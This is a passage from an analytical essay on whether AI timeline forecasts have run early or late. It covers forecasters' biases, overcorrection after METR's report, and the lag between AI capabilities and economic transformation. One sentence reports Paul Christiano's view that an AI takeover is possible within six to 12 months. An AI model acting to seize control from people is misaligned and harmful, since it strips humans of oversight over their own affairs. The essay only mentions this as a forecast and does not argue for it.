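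Anyone can make two biases offset each other by deciding which way each one runs after seeing the results. Directions that people stated in advance are a fairer test, and they have a mixed record:

- Company leaders have obvious reasons to give early dates, and their recent forecasts were slightly early.
- In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Cotra's dates were too late, and Karnofsky leaned the same way. The growth rates have borne them out.
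- Career choice should make AI researchers' dates too early. On intellectual tasks they were too late.
- The AI Futures Project thought Anthropic's staff overestimated their uplift. By November it seemed to have discounted their reports too heavily.
- Prediction platforms should give early dates. Two Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI were too early, but the 2020 forecast was probably far too late.

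Of the five cases, two are successes, one is a clear failure and two are still hard to call. The 30% chance of a wrong label used in the calculation is therefore not too high, although five cases are far too few to measure that chance.

Researchers' choice of career probably did make their forecast dates earlier, but other errors outweighed that effect. A convincing explanation of one bias doesn't establish whether a method's forecasts are too early or too late overall, so a forecaster who wants to pair two methods needs a track record for each as well as an explanation.

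Lawlor and colleagues' rule of stating the expected directions of bias is a partial remedy. In forecasting, it would work best if people wrote down the direction of each method's bias before a set of milestones resolved. They could then use the outcomes to test whether they had the directions right.

### Fast progress and overcorrection

Most of the late errors come from forecasts that resolved between 2022 and 2026, when AI progress sped up. If a single unexpected acceleration caused these errors, the same forecasters might be too early in a slower period. Sarma and colleagues think another slump in AI is still plausible. The possible causes they list include a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation.

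If progress slowed to its old pace, part of the late bias would probably remain, because two of its sources did not depend on progress accelerating: the superforecasters' low spending forecasts and the habit of extending exponential trends in a straight line.

Forecasters learn from their errors, so a bias measured on their old forecasts may not apply to their new ones. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. For the end of 2026 he predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours, about twice what most forecasters expected, and in October he thought this was on track. Subtracting years from his current dates because his older ones were late would correct the same mistake twice.

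Forecasters can also overcorrect, as Lifland and colleagues apparently did when they lowered their estimates of AI's effect on research after *AI 2027* proved too early.

Other forecasters may now be overcorrecting toward dates that are too early. Mowshowitz describes many people changing their dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Ord, Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns white-collar work as easily as a person does, which is a much less demanding milestone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks progress could soon be very rapid, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. If METR overestimated the acceleration, the forecasts that relied on its report will all be too early for the same reason, even if many of them agree.

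A forecast can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers worked to meet. Forecasts of early AGI may attract money and talent that bring it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. These effects make it even harder to judge a forecaster's bias from the actual arrival date.

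### Capabilities and economic change

A forecaster can give dates that are too late for AI capabilities and too early for their economic effects. In that case, the forecaster's errors on benchmarks are a poor guide to their errors about transformative AI, which requires society to change.

The errors so far depend on what is being forecast. Forecasters were late on mathematics, programming and revenue, but most were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Even *AI 2027*, which was early on most measures, forecast annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

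Predictions that AI would replace whole occupations have tended to be early. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who made the forecast about radiologists, has admitted he was wrong about jobs.

Correct forecasts of GDP and employment are weak evidence of skill at forecasting transformation, since predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, thought the economy would stay mostly normal for a while. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found AI had little effect on the labour market through early 2024. That could mean AI will spread slowly, or it could be the start of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before its benefits appear in the statistics.

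Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found safe ways to shorten them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by two of the three and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, a company leader could correctly predict when AGI will arrive and still expect its effects decades too early.

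The date of transformation is the date of the capability plus the time society takes to change. Suppose the capability arrives in 2032 and society takes another 11 years to change, so transformation comes in 2043. A forecaster who expects the capability in 2040 and a three-year lag also predicts 2043, because the expected capability date is eight years too late and the expected lag is eight years too short. Correcting only the first error would move the forecast for transformation to 2035, eight years too early.

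The errors can also add up. If a company leader expects the capability in 2028 and transformation one year later, the forecast of 2029 is 14 years early. Four of those years come from the error in the capability date and ten from the error in the lag.

Kapoor and colleagues give another reason to be careful about milestones. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Most resolved milestones, such as scores on mathematics and programming tests, are easy to check. A late bias in forecasts of those milestones may therefore be weak evidence even of when AI will be capable of open-ended work.

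Revenue is the best evidence against that conclusion. Forecasters also expected AI revenue to arrive later than it did, and customers can pay for work that has no automatic test. But companies can still earn a lot by selling AI for the work that is easiest to check, so the revenue evidence weakens that conclusion but doesn't rule it out.

AI might also shorten the lag. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment, which would make the decades that factories took to benefit from electricity a poor guide. Kapoor and colleagues think this view often ignores organisational, regulatory and social obstacles. Neither side has a track record to cite, because this lag begins only when the capability exists. The known late bias is therefore a reason to move forecasts of narrow capabilities earlier, but a much weaker reason to move forecasts of transformative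 AI by the same number of years.
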